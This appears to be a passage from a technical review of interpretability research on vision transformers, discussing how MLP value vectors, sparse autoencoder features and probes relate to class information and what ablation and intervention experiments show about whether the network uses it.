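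If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller V, a calculation can increase usable information, as deciphering a message does. The definition requires V to include predictors that ignore M, so usable information is never negative. Xu and colleagues also prove that one can estimate it from a limited sample with a known margin of error if the predictors in V are simple enough. By contrast, mutual information is hard to estimate when the input has many dimensions.

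Mutual information and usable information can differ widely for an attention coefficient, which can be positive or negative. Suppose spider and lizard images are equally common, and the coefficient is +2 for half of the spider images, −2 for the other half and 0 for all lizard images. The coefficient determines the class, so the mutual information is one bit. But in a linear classifier, any nonzero weight on the coefficient raises the spider score for half of the spider images and lowers it by the same amount for the other half. The best weight is therefore zero, and so is the usable information. If the classifier receives the absolute value of the coefficient instead, it obtains the full bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about entire representations, which can have high total information but low usable information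 when they encode the label in a strongly nonlinear form.

On the direct route to the class scores, a coefficient multiplies the value vector's static scores. One could therefore restrict V to predictors that change the class scores in proportion to these static scores, leaving only the overall strength and a constant for each class free. The usable information would then measure how much the coefficient helps predict the class when it acts only through the value vector. The coefficient of the invented neuron that responds to mown grass and promotes tennis balls greatly helps an unrestricted predictor recognise lawn mowers, but a restricted predictor would gain nothing from the lawn mower images, because the value vector's static score for "lawn mower" is zero.

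### Do the most active keys lead to the correct class?

Vilas and colleagues ran their seven models on five random images of every class and counted how often strongly activated keys belong to value vectors that promote the correct class. They did not measure class information in bits. For every token in every layer, they took the five keys with the highest coefficients and looked up the five classes that each matching value vector promotes most. The key-value agreement rate is the share of tokens for which these lists include the correct class. They do not specify whether one list out of five is enough, but that is the more plausible reading. Under that reading, five random lists would include the correct class for about 2.5% of tokens in a model with 1,000 classes.

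In the earlier blocks, attention layers had higher agreement rates than MLP layers. The rate peaked in the penultimate blocks for MLP layers and in the last blocks for attention layers, and the attention peaks were generally higher. In the weights, by contrast, MLP layers had the higher class-value agreement scores. The researchers conclude that attention layers promote classes more weakly than MLP layers but in more image tokens. The average-pooled model again showed little agreement in either type of layer.

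The attention figures need more caution than the MLP figures, because the rotation that leaves an attention head's function unchanged still changes which five keys are most active and which classes their value vectors promote. In both kinds of layer, ranking by coefficient also ignores the lengths of the value vectors, so the five most active memories may not be the five that contribute most.

In every model except the average-pooled one, the agreement rate in the penultimate MLP layers was significantly higher for images that the model classified correctly. Most models also showed a smaller difference in the deeper attention layers. Vilas and colleagues infer that the key-value mechanism has a meaningful effect on performance. But the difference could also arise without such an effect, because the rate is always measured against the correct class. When a model mistakes an impala for an ibex,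 active value vectors that promote "ibex" count as disagreement, even though they match the model's answer. If the most active value vectors tend to match whatever the model predicts, misclassified images will have lower rates whether or not those vectors cause the prediction. Repeating the count with the predicted class in place of the correct one would help to separate the two explanations.

A layer's output is a sum, and its top class may not be the top class of any of its largest terms. Suppose one memory adds 3 to the score for "hamster" and 2 to "beaver", while another adds 3 to "otter" and 2 to "beaver". Together they add 4 to "beaver" and 3 to each of the others, so the layer's top class is "beaver", which is not the top class of either memory.

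Vilas and colleagues compared each layer's top class with the top classes of its five most active memories. In the penultimate MLP layers of all models except the average-pooled one, the layer's top class matched at least one of the five in 50% to 70% of cases. Attention layers combined their memories more. Even in the last blocks, their top class matched at least one of the five in less than 30% of cases, except in the model fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

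Five random memories would match the layer's top class about once in 200 cases, so the MLP figures are far above chance. They don't show that vision transformers combine fewer memories than the 2020 language model, even though they look better than its result, because the language model has far more possible outputs, which makes an exact match harder. A match also doesn't show that the matching memory decided the layer's output, because dozens of weaker memories may have promoted the same class.

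The penultimate blocks also stand out in an analysis of whole layers. Vilas and colleagues projected each layer's input and output onto the classes and measured the share of tokens for which the correct class scored higher in the output than in the input. For MLP layers, this share peaked around the penultimate blocks and was below chance elsewhere, again except in the average-pooled model. For attention layers, it was above chance during at least some stages, usually by more for [CLS] than for image tokens. This is expected, because [CLS] receives information about the image only through attention.

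### How early the correct class becomes readable

Recordings of single coefficients leave out everything that the other neurons have written into a token. Class identifiability measures the complete state of the token. One multiplies it by the class matrix, sorts the classes by score and finds the position of the correct class, counting from zero:

r = 1 − position / number of classes

A score of 1 means that the correct class is first. If 50 of 1,000 classes score higher, r is 0.95. The class identifiability rate is the share of image tokens that have a score of exactly 1. Vilas and colleagues report it for the last block of each model:

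| Model | Image tokens with the correct class first | Images with at least one such token | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.7% | 95.6% | 81.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.0% | 97.5% | 85.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 72.6% | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| Better ImageNet-21k labels | 78.5% | 95.5% | 86.3% |
| Fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | 90.4% | not given | not given |
| Added alignment module | 79.6% | 96.3% | 85.0% |
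| Average-pooled | 52.1% | 98.5% | 84.1% |

Random guessing would rank the correct class first for 0.1% of tokens, or 1% in the CIFAR-100 model. In the standard models, training does not connect image tokens to the class matrix, so it does not directly produce the high rates.

In all six models with complete figures, the share of images with at least one correct token is higher than the model's accuracy. The researchers conclude that even misclassified images keep some information about the correct class. That is fair, but the 196 tokens in an image may favour many different classes, and only someone who already knows the label can pick out a correct one. Even independent random guesses at 196 tokens would include the correct class for about 18% of images.

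The average-pooled model has the lowest rate of correct single tokens but the highest share of images with at least one correct token. It classifies from the average of all tokens, so a token can help without ranking the correct class first.

Vilas and colleagues also used object outlines to separate tokens that show the object from those that show the background. The correct class emerged earlier and more strongly in the object tokens, but in the deeper blocks both kinds had high scores for it. A deep image token can therefore contain information about a class that its own patch does not show, so a single neuron's high coefficient at a patch of grass may depend on a dog elsewhere in the picture.

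*Lab Note*, a research blog post from January 2026, repeated the measurement for the [CLS] token of ViT-B/16 and compared identifiability with accuracy. The results broadly agreed with those of 2023. At layer 5, however, identifiability was about 95% while accuracy was about 10%. The correct class often ranked in the top 5% of classes but rarely first.

Coarse information is enough to produce such a gap. ImageNet has about 120 dog breeds. If a token's state ranked all of them above the other classes, but in random order, the correct breed would rank about 60th on average. Identifiability for dog images would then be 0.94, but accuracy would be below 1%. Knowing for certain that the correct class is one of 50 candidates provides 4.3 of the 9.97 bits needed to pick out one class in 1,000. So an identifiability score of 0.95 may reflect substantial information about the image, but it does not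 mean that the token identifies the class.

The blog post also trained a separate linear probe for each layer. In the earlier layers, these probes predicted the label from [CLS] much more accurately than the final classifier did. The network therefore represents the label differently from layer to layer, so a weak class projection of an early value vector does not prove that the vector is unrelated to classes. A successful probe also does not prove that the network uses the information the probe detects. In the same experiments, shuffling early [CLS] tokens between images barely affected the predictions.

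### Do the images that activate a neuron show the class it promotes?

To compute the agreement rate, one starts from an image and looks up the active neurons. One can also start from a neuron, find the images that activate it most and compare their labels with the classes its value vector promotes. For value vector 40 of ViT-B/32, one would check whether the photographs with the highest coefficients show spiders. The studies of vision models described next examined one side of this comparison or came close to the full comparison, but none reports it for value vectors.

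Research on which images activate a neuron began with convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers before vision transformers. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) defined an index of how strongly a neuron in such a network favours a single class. The index is based on the labels of the images that activate the neuron most, with each label weighted by the strength of the activation. It is close to 1 if a single class accounts for most of the activation, and 0 if every image has a different label.

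*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) used a similar measure on the MLP neurons of CLIP's image network. The researchers made 500 simple synthetic images with known properties such as colour and position, ranked them by each neuron's activation, and counted the properties among the top images. They calculated the entropy of these counts. Low entropy means a few properties dominate, so the neuron is selective. The same calculation works with class labels, but synthetic images can only show selectivity for properties the researchers included.

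The closest evidence on classes comes from *ReMem* (2025), a paper on training small models with the help of large vision transformers. It sets neurons in one of the top MLP blocks to zero to find the ten that most influence the output, then examines the images that these neurons affect. It describes the neurons' specialities as "highly predictive of the class label". This suggests that influential late neurons often respond to images of particular classes. But ten neurons chosen for their influence do not represent a layer of thousands, and the paper does not compare the images with the class projections of the value vectors.

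*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) examined whether a neuron's preferred inputs depend on the particular training run. The researchers gave the same inputs to independently trained models and correlated the activations of their MLP neurons. They kept reliable pairs in which each neuron was the other's best match. In the examples shown, both neurons in a pair fire on the same images, which share a recognisable theme. Some keys therefore detect patterns that different networks learn independently. The matched neurons' value vectors could still differ, because the matching uses only activations.

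The top images can also misrepresent a neuron. Suppose the five-class spider neuron fires on 250 images, 50 from each class. If garden spiders produce slightly higher coefficients than the rest, the ten strongest images may all show garden spiders, and a researcher who looks only at those ten would conclude that the neuron detects one class. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares all pairs of images in a large set, so it does not need a fixed number of top images. It averages the pairs' similarity, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the neuron strongly. This MonoSemanticity score ranges from −1 to 1. A high score means the images that activate the neuron strongly are alike, though possibly in colour or setting instead of class.

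A full test would need little more than existing recordings. For each neuron in MLP layer 11, one would check how often the label of a strongly activating image is among the value vector's top five classes. If value vectors were randomly reassigned to keys within the layer, this would happen about one time in 200. The reassignment is also a good control, because it keeps the same activating images and promoted classes and changes only how they are paired.

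### What language models show about the two sides

Language models offer better evidence on how a unit's inputs relate to its outputs, because words can describe both. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active mainly in text about business and competition and makes words about war more likely. The two descriptions together suggest that the feature helps to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", a role that neither description captures alone.

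Of 100 sparse autoencoder features compared by hand, 23% had input and output descriptions that complemented each other. One such feature responded to political events but promoted words for days, weeks and months. In another 23%, the outputs formed a broader category than the inputs. A further 13% showed no clear relation, but this share may be higher in an ordinary layer because the comparison covered only features that had passed both tests.

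Combining the descriptions worked better than using either alone. For Gemma-2, the combinations beat the best single method by 6% to 10% in both the input test and the output test. Such a gain would be unexpected if the input and output sides contained the same information.

Something similar is plausible in vision transformers. The key of value vector 2 in ViT-B/16, which promotes boathouses, gondolas and water buffalo, might respond to any stretch of calm water, including in photographs of ducks. The top images would then have water in common, the class projection would show boats and buffalo, and both would describe the neuron correctly. A count that accepts only matching classes would record this neuron as a failure, even if promoting those classes near water improves the model's predictions.

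The dataset limits input-side descriptions too. Up to 29% of the features in some Gemma-2 autoencoders had never been active in the available recordings. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues activated such features with prompts built from output words, the prompt usually needed only a start marker and one word. A neuron that is inactive on 50,000 ImageNet photographs may likewise respond to something absent from them.

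### Mixed neurons

Counting is even harder when a neuron responds to unrelated things. Suppose a neuron fires on all images from five spider classes and five musical instrument classes, or one image in 100. Its average mutual information is 0.081 bits, compared with 0.045 for the neuron that detects only spiders. But when it fires, it provides 6.64 bits about the class, compared with 7.64 for the spider neuron. A ranking by mutual information would therefore place the mixed neuron above the spider neuron, even though it is less informative about each image that activates it.

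If a neuron responds equally often to spiders and drums but its value vector promotes only spiders, half of its firings support the wrong class. A researcher who looks at the ten images that activate it most may see only spiders and count the neuron as a success, or only drums and count it as a failure. The network can still tell the classes apart by combining neurons. For example, if a second neuron responds to spiders and lorries, only a spider activates both.

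*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual explanation for such neurons, called superposition. In this account, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the activation space. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so they overlap, and one neuron takes part in several features. If this is correct, a single neuron is often the wrong unit for measuring class information.

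### Sparse autoencoders on vision transformers

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the underlying features. It rewrites an activation x as

x ≈ z_1·d_1 + z_2·d_2 + … + z_n·d_n + b

where most of the numbers z are zero for any given input. This resembles the formula for an MLP layer, with z_k in place of the memory coefficient and d_k in place of the value vector. The three readings of "contains class information" therefore apply to its features as well. One can project d_k onto the classes, record z_k on labelled images, or remove the feature and see what changes.

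*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer of three models: a supervised vision transformer, CLIP, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. For each layer, the researchers rated whether 640 displays of features and neurons showed a clear pattern, without knowing which type each display was. Sixteen people from outside the field also gave ratings. Both groups found the features significantly easier to interpret than the neurons at all layers. Scores were higher in the early and late layers than in the middle, where some features seemed to represent abstract things such as the space between two objects.

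The researchers also described about 6,600 features by hand. Early features mostly respond to colours, lines and other local patterns, while later ones more often respond to objects. One feature in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits inside a single patch. A feature in layer 5 responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animal. Neither corners nor foreheads are ImageNet classes, although a forehead could help to tell an animal from a vehicle.

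They then searched for small sets of units that account for a model's score for a class. Across 1,500 ImageNet images and a range of set sizes, features preserved 94.1% of the supervised transformer's score, where 0% is the score with no units kept. Neurons preserved 61.4%. Random sets preserved 30.2% and 24.9%. The gap was wider in CLIP, where features preserved 82.3% and neurons 32.4%. However, these neurons appear to be single coordinates of the residual stream, not the MLP neurons that value vectors belong to, so the comparison does not show that MLP neurons are equally poor units.

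Features in vision transformers are also less sparse than those in language models. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, trained autoencoders with 49,152 features on CLIP. More than 500 features were active for each image patch in a model with 32-pixel patches, compared with 12 to 74 per token in GPT-2 small. When the researchers allowed only 64 or 128 active features, some features still mixed unrelated things. Part of the difference may come from the size of the units, because the model divides an image into only about 50 patches, whereas GPT-2 handles texts of 1,024 tokens. The researchers also suggest that images are denser in information and that training methods developed for text may not suit them. When 500 features are active, knowing one of them leaves most of the token's content unexplained.

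Many features that affect a classification do not represent the class itself. *Inside the Visual Mind* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a presentation of their work on CLIP, shows a waterbird in front of a land background. The four strongest features were "bird", "water", "tree" and "rock", and the model predicted "landbird" with 54% confidence. When the tree and rock features were set to zero, it predicted "waterbird" with 89% confidence. This is one selected example, but it fits the general problem with top images. A feature that responds to trees can carry information about a kind of bird because the two often occur together in photographs.

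Researchers do not agree on how to measure whether a feature represents a single thing. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a test from language models. A language model reads captions of image patches together with a feature's activation on each patch, and writes a description of the feature. It then uses the description to predict activations on five other images that strongly activate the feature and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. The researchers checked the method in a study with human participants, and found that standard measures such as sparsity, reconstruction error and the MonoSemanticity score did not correlate with one another or with the new score. A claim that autoencoder features are "more monosemantic" than neurons therefore depends on the measure used.

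*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) relates its measure of monosemanticity to classes by training a linear probe to predict the class from the autoencoder's features. It then sets the features with the largest probe weights for one class to zero and measures how far accuracy for that class falls. This shows which features the probe depends on to recognise the class, but the vision transformer itself might use others.

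Even a good autoencoder may not have one feature per class. In *ClasSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) point out that a class may be split across several features, mixed with other concepts or missing entirely, and that autoencoders trained from different random starting points find substantially different features. Their method uses class labels during training and learns, alongside the autoencoder, a table assigning features to the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The score for a class is the share of an image's active features that are assigned to it. If an image activates 40 features and 30 of them are assigned to "Siamese cat", that class scores 0.75. A feature can be assigned to several classes, so each breed doesn't need its own feature for fur.

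On CLIP's image vectors, the learned table closely matched one the researchers later estimated from separate images. This shows that a network's activations can be rewritten in features that largely correspond to the classes. But the labels guided the training, so a feature for "Siamese cat" may have a neat boundary because of them, and CLIP itself may have no corresponding unit.

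## Evidence from interventions: whether the model uses the class information

A neuron's coefficient can predict an image's class without affecting the network's answer. Testing whether the network uses this class information therefore requires changing something inside the network.

### Ways to intervene on a value vector

Neuron j adds m_j·v_j to a token, so an experimenter can change the coefficient or the value vector.

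| Intervention | What the neuron then adds | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Set the coefficient to zero | Nothing | The neuron's whole contribution, including any constant part |
| Set it to its average over many images | The same vector for every image | Only the part that varies between images |
| Copy it from another image | What it would add for that image | The difference between the two images |
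| Raise it, for example by doubling | More of the same vector | What the value vector can do to the prediction |
| Edit the value vector | A different vector, in the usual amount | The effect of the direction in which the neuron writes |

Setting a neuron's coefficient to zero and setting it to its average can have very different effects. Suppose the coefficient lies between 1.9 and 2.1 for every image. Later layers have adapted to the nearly constant vector the neuron adds, so setting the coefficient to zero may do great damage, even though the neuron hardly distinguishes one image from another. Setting it to its average, about 2, would change almost nothing. For a neuron that fires on one image in 200 with a coefficient of 3, the average is 0.015, so the two interventions are practically the same.

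Any replacement can also push a token into a state that the later layers did not receive in training. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, separate this damage from the loss of information. They replaced a random half of the memory coefficients in the attention layers of ViT-B/16. Accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images fell from 80.3% to 48.7% with either zeros or averages, 47.7% with each neuron's most common value, and 39.3% with values copied from an image of random pixels. The first three methods did not differ significantly, probably because most of these coefficients are centred on zero. The choice of method may matter more for MLP neurons, which they did not test, because the activation function there favours positive values.

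Raising a value vector's coefficient shows what the vector can do, which may differ from what it does in practice. If the coefficient never exceeds 3 on real photographs, a prediction that changes when it is set to 30 is weak evidence of how the network normally classifies.

Redundancy can cause the opposite problem by hiding an effect that exists. Suppose "barn spider" leads the next class by 3 points, and two neurons each contribute 2 points to that lead. Removing either one leaves a 1-point lead and the same prediction, but removing both puts "barn spider" 1 point behind. An experimenter who removed one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters. In self-repair, which Gandelsman and colleagues observed in CLIP, later layers also hide effects by compensating for the missing input.

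Layer normalisation also complicates the measurement, because it rescales what remains after units are removed. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), which looks for groups of connected units that represent a concept, therefore measures accuracy instead of class scores in transformers. Removing the groups it found lowered accuracy by 33.85 percentage points, while removing the same number of random units lowered it by 0.81 points. However, accuracy is often too coarse for a single neuron, because a class score can change a lot before another class overtakes it.

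### Information that a probe can read but the network does not need

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains why a successful linear probe does not show that a network uses the information the probe detects. Probes that rely on different directions in the activations can be equally accurate, so accuracy cannot establish which of these directions, if any, the later layers use. To find out, an experimenter has to change the activations along a candidate direction and see whether the output changes.

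Vilas and colleagues ran one such test by removing image tokens. They trained a separate probe for every token position and layer of ViT-B/32, with ten training images per class, and scored each token by how highly its probe ranked the correct class. Then they removed tokens in order of score and measured the model's accuracy. If the scores reflected importance, removing the highest-scoring tokens first would reduce accuracy much more than removing the lowest-scoring first. In some inner layers the probes identified the class more accurately than the class projection did, but their scores did not significantly predict which tokens were important for the model's accuracy.

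The researchers compared this with a ranking based on the class projection. They projected the [CLS] token onto the classes after each attention layer and calculated how much the score for the class of interest would improve if [CLS] attended more to each image token. When they removed the least important tokens first, the model's accuracy held or improved with up to 60% of the tokens gone. The area under the accuracy curve was 83.6% in this order and 41.3% in the reverse order. An established method for finding relevant image regions did about equally well, with 84.5% and 39.3%.

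The second ranking replaces the trained probe with the network's own class matrix, but it also uses gradients through the attention weights, which measure influence on [CLS]. The probe scores only measure what a token contains. The experiment therefore shows that readable class information is a poor guide to a token's importance, but not that the class projection would be a better guide without the gradients.

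*Lab Note* tested the [CLS] token in five vision transformers trained in different ways. At a chosen layer, it shuffled the [CLS] tokens within batches of 128 images, so that nearly every image continued through the network with another image's token. Linear probes recovered more label information from [CLS] in later layers, yet shuffling did not reduce the models' accuracy until the last layers. Some models also classify from other tokens. When those other sources were switched off where possible, shuffling in the last layer reduced accuracy to chance, which confirms that the shuffling worked. Shuffling had little effect on the CLIP model at any layer because that model does not use [CLS] for its output.

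The post concludes that the network never uses the early information in [CLS]. This slightly overstates the evidence, because accuracy changes only when the top-scoring class changes, so early [CLS] information could still shift the scores a little. But a shuffled token brings in evidence for the wrong class, and the later layers evidently overcome it. For a value vector in an early or middle block, the coefficient at [CLS] may therefore be the wrong one to record, even if it predicts the class well, because what the neuron adds to the image tokens is more likely to affect the result.

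Two further interventions by Vilas and colleagues show that image tokens build up class information by exchanging information with one another and do not need [CLS] to do so. When the researchers set all attention between different image tokens in ViT-B/32 to zero, the share of last-block image tokens that rank the correct class first fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, about the rate of random guessing. Cutting the attention between image tokens and [CLS] left this share unchanged.

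This fall may overstate how much a token depends on information from the others. A token that can no longer attend to the others receives a very unusual attention update in every block, which may disrupt its state for reasons unrelated to the missing information. Vilas and colleagues found a smaller effect with a milder intervention, in which they removed either the background tokens or the object tokens from the input. Without the background, the share of object tokens that ranked the correct class first fell from 71.91% to 44.70%. Without the object, the share of background tokens that did so fell from 56.24% to 38.68%. More than a third of background tokens therefore ranked the correct class first even though the network had not received the object. A value vector that promotes "zebra" may be active because of savannah grass, and the prototype for "zebra" may include such surroundings.

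These figures all concern what the tokens contain. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared this with what the network uses. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 to count black squares and rectangles in synthetic images, with the counts 1 to 10 as classes. Each shape fills its patches exactly, so every image token shows either part of a shape or nothing. They took pairs of images with different numbers of shapes, copied a token's state from one run into the other at a chosen layer, and checked whether the predicted count changed. They also trained linear probes to read the count from single tokens.

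| Token and layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does copying the token change the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Shape present in both images, middle layers | Only weakly | Yes |
| Shape present in both images, final layers | Yes, above 90% | No |
| [CLS], middle layers | Yes, about 90% | No |
| [CLS], final layers | Yes | Yes |

The effect in the middle layers is surprising because the copied token shows a shape that both images contain. When the token came from the image with two shapes, the model's prediction for the other image still changed from 1 to 2. The token must therefore have carried something about the rest of its original image. It did not carry the exact count, though, since a token copied from an image with three shapes raised the prediction from 1 to 2 but never to 3. Huang and Chang confirmed the general pattern on 20 pairs of images.

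Part of the result for the final layers follows from the architecture, since nothing in an image token can reach [CLS] after the last attention layer. The weak readings in the middle layers may be partly due to the probes, which had only about 750 training images for 768 inputs. Counting shapes also differs from recognising ImageNet classes, but the finding about [CLS] agrees with the shuffling experiment, which used natural photographs.

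A direction can also strongly affect the output without being informative. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an extreme example in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model for text and images, using 250 prompts from each of two kinds of task. At one layer, the direction with the strongest effect on the output distinguished the two tasks with only 54.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and an average of 82.5% for random directions. But pushing the activations along it had an effect 38 standard deviations above that of random directions of the same length. A value vector could likewise have a large effect even if its coefficient has little mutual information with the class.

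### Influential neuron paths

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, intervened on MLP neurons directly. They looked for a "path" of one neuron per MLP layer that together have the greatest influence on the probability p of the correct class. To score a set of neurons, they scale all of their activations m_1 to m_N from zero to their actual values, by a factor α that runs from 0 to 1, and add up the gradients along the way:

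JAS = (m_1 + … + m_N) · ∫ (∂p/∂m_1 + … + ∂p/∂m_N) dα

The joint attribution score (JAS) uses an integral, which is approximated in practice by a sum over 20 steps. It extends integrated gradients, an older method that multiplies each activation only by its own gradient. The integrated gradients total equals the change in the probability p when the neurons are switched from off to on. JAS also multiplies each activation by the other neurons' gradients, so it does not generally equal that change. For example, if two neurons have activations of 4 and 1 and constant gradients of 0 and 0.1, the probability changes by 0.1, but the JAS is (4 + 1) × (0 + 0.1) = 0.5. The reported score for one model is 1.0086, although a probability cannot change by more than 1. It is better to use the score to choose neurons and to judge that choice by the interventions.

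A model with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons has about 7 × 10⁴¹ possible paths, far too many to compare. The search therefore goes layer by layer. It tries every neuron in the first layer and keeps the one with the highest score, then tries every neuron in the second layer together with the first choice, and continues this way to the last layer. This requires computing 36,864 scores per image. The search cannot change earlier choices, so it may miss a better path that starts with a lower-scoring neuron.

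Wang and colleagues then set the chosen neurons to zero or doubled them. They compared their paths with the most active neuron in each layer and with Influence Pattern, an earlier method that follows gradients from neuron to neuron. The table shows the change in ImageNet accuracy in percentage points. MAE-B/16 is a masked autoencoder, a model that learns to reconstruct hidden patches of images, and was then trained to classify images.

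| Model | Intervention | Most active neurons | Influence Pattern | Neuron path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Zero | +0.07 | −0.50 | −2.40 |
| ViT-B/16 | Double | −0.33 | +0.46 | +2.04 |
| ViT-B/32 | Zero | −0.15 | −1.24 | −3.81 |
| ViT-B/32 | Double | −0.45 | +0.83 | +3.06 |
| ViT-L/32 | Zero | +0.16 | −1.41 | −5.28 |
| ViT-L/32 | Double | −0.86 | +1.12 | +5.02 |
| MAE-B/16 | Zero | −2.80 | −15.67 | −26.50 |
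| MAE-B/16 | Double | −1.00 | +4.15 | +7.28 |

Intervening on just 12 of the 36,864 neurons in ViT-B/16 can raise or lower accuracy by more than two points. Intervening on the most active neurons had almost no effect in the three supervised models. A high coefficient evidently does not make a neuron influential, which matters for the 2023 key-value agreement rates because they count the classes promoted by the five most active memories.

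The gains from doubling are less impressive than they look, because the search uses the correct label to select neurons separately for each image. It finds neurons that support the right answer, so strengthening them should help. The formulas for the two baselines do not contain the label, which puts them at a disadvantage. A useful control would be to search for a path that supports a wrong class and see whether doubling it makes the model give that wrong answer just as easily.

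Before they developed the path method, Wang and colleagues scored neurons one at a time and took the five most influential for each image. ViT-B/16 and MAE-B/16 have almost the same structure and both learned to classify ImageNet, but the distributions of these neurons over the layers were nearly inverted, with many in one model where the other had few. The late blocks in which Vilas and colleagues found most class information in supervised models may therefore be the wrong place to look in a model with different early training. MAE-B/16 also lost eleven times as much accuracy as ViT-B/16 when its path was set to zero. Yet its joint attribution score was much lower (0.0095 compared with 0.4078), so the score can't be used to compare how much two models depend on their paths.

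The paths of different images from the same class overlap. Wang and colleagues took 50 images from each class and counted how often each neuron appeared in a path. In most layers, a few neurons appeared far more often than the rest. The researchers show this in plots for selected classes and give no overall rate. They also compared the counts between classes and found, again in examples, that classes with similar counts tend to be similar in meaning. This would make sense if the value vectors of the frequent neurons promote groups of related classes, as in the lists from 2023, but the researchers did not check this by projecting those vectors onto the classes.

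In another experiment, they used 40 images of each class to choose the most important neurons and tested the model on the other 10. When they set all but five MLP neurons per layer to zero, accuracy was still 54.1%. They infer that most neurons are redundant. However, the five neurons depend on the class of the test image. A photograph of a barn spider is tested with the neurons chosen for barn spiders, so the choice already provides part of the answer. Keeping the five most active neurons per layer instead gave 53.2%. Accuracy also fell when they kept more than five neurons per layer, as expected if the selection provides part of the answer and a larger selection is less specific to the class.

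### Removing the neurons of one class

In 2018, before vision transformers were introduced, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues removed single units from convolutional networks and found that a unit's selectivity for a class was a poor guide to its importance for overall accuracy. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) discusses work that qualified this finding by showing that removing one neuron usually changes overall accuracy very little, but can change the accuracy for individual classes a lot and even improve the recognition of an unrelated class. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, in a small, fully connected network, removing one unit hurt the recognition of many classes, while removing another hurt one class much more than all the others.

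The difference between overall and per-class accuracy is even larger with ImageNet. If accuracy for one class falls from 80% to zero and the other 999 classes stay the same, overall accuracy falls by only 0.08 percentage points. An experiment on class information therefore has to report accuracy for each class separately.

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, studied the effect of removing neurons from a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups such as fish or insects. They compared each MLP neuron's average activation on one group with its average on the whole dataset. They then removed the neurons most specific to that group until accuracy on it had fallen by about 50% or 80%, and measured the effect on the other groups.

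Removing the neurons for one group also affected related groups. For example, removing those for insects affected other invertebrates, and fish, aquatic mammals and reptiles were also affected together. Removing one group's neurons could harm a second group more than removing the second group's neurons harmed the first. When the researchers aimed for a drop of 80%, the damage became much less selective. They suggest that the attention layers, which they did not change, still carried a strong signal for the group.

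The neurons removed for each group made up 12.5% of all MLP neurons on average, or about 4,600. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion in *ReMem* that single neurons or small sets of them in the top MLP blocks act as experts for particular classes. Both could still be true, because selecting neurons by activation may include thousands that respond to a group without helping the model recognise it. The pattern of overlaps between the groups' neurons was also quite similar in a network with random weights, so some of the overlap must come from similarities between the images and is not evidence of learned class information.

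*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports a similar result for a general-purpose audio model, where removing class-specific neurons affected classification more than removing random ones. Here too, accuracy improved for some classes ("country" and "pop" in a test with music genres), perhaps because the model had relied too heavily on the removed neurons.

### Permanent edits to the weights

An experimenter can also make an intervention permanent by changing the weights. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, did so for a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ten ImageNet classes. He trained a sparse autoencoder on the final state of the [CLS] token and found that each class had one dominant feature. The autoencoder's weights give the share c_j that the feature has in each coordinate j of the [CLS] state. To suppress the feature, he multiplied every weight w_ij of the final classifier, for class i and coordinate j,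 by

max(0, 1 − α·|c_j|)

where α sets the strength of the edit. Coordinates that are important to the feature lose most of their influence on the class scores, and the others keep theirs. After he suppressed the dominant feature for "church", the model recognised almost no churches, while its accuracy on the other nine classes was largely unchanged. He reports similar success with the other classes.

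Flovik measures how strongly a class depends on a feature by finding how large α must be for the class score, excluding the constant term, to reach zero. Suppose three coordinates contribute 4, 2 and −1 to a score, and their values of |c_j| are 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The score starts at 5 and at first falls by 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.2 per unit of α, so a simple estimate of the threshold is 5/2.2 = 2.3. But the first contribution reaches zero at α = 2 and stays there, so the score then falls by only 0.2 per unit and reaches zero at α = 5. For the vision transformer, the simple estimate was far too low in most cases for this reason. The predictions also changed well before the score reached zero, because another class only has to score higher than the correct one.

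At this point in the network, it is easy to stop the model recognising churches without affecting the other classes. Subtracting a large number from the constant term of the "church" score would do it, without any knowledge of features. Flovik made a more informative edit to a convolutional network. He suppressed a feature that responds to tower-like structures in photographs of both churches and petrol pumps. Accuracy fell for petrol pumps but hardly changed for churches, which the network can also recognise from other features, such as stained glass. The network therefore depended on the tower feature for only one of the two classes in which it was present. In tests on the same kind of network with 100 classes, the features overlapped more and the edits had more side effects.

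Flovik edits the class matrix and leaves the value vectors of the MLP layers unchanged. No published experiment appears to have removed or edited the value vectors best aligned with a class, then compared the accuracy for that class with the accuracy for others. Vilas and colleagues state that they did not explore model editing. *Modularity in Transformers* comes closest by removing neurons, but Pochinkov and colleagues chose them by their activations, which depend on the keys.

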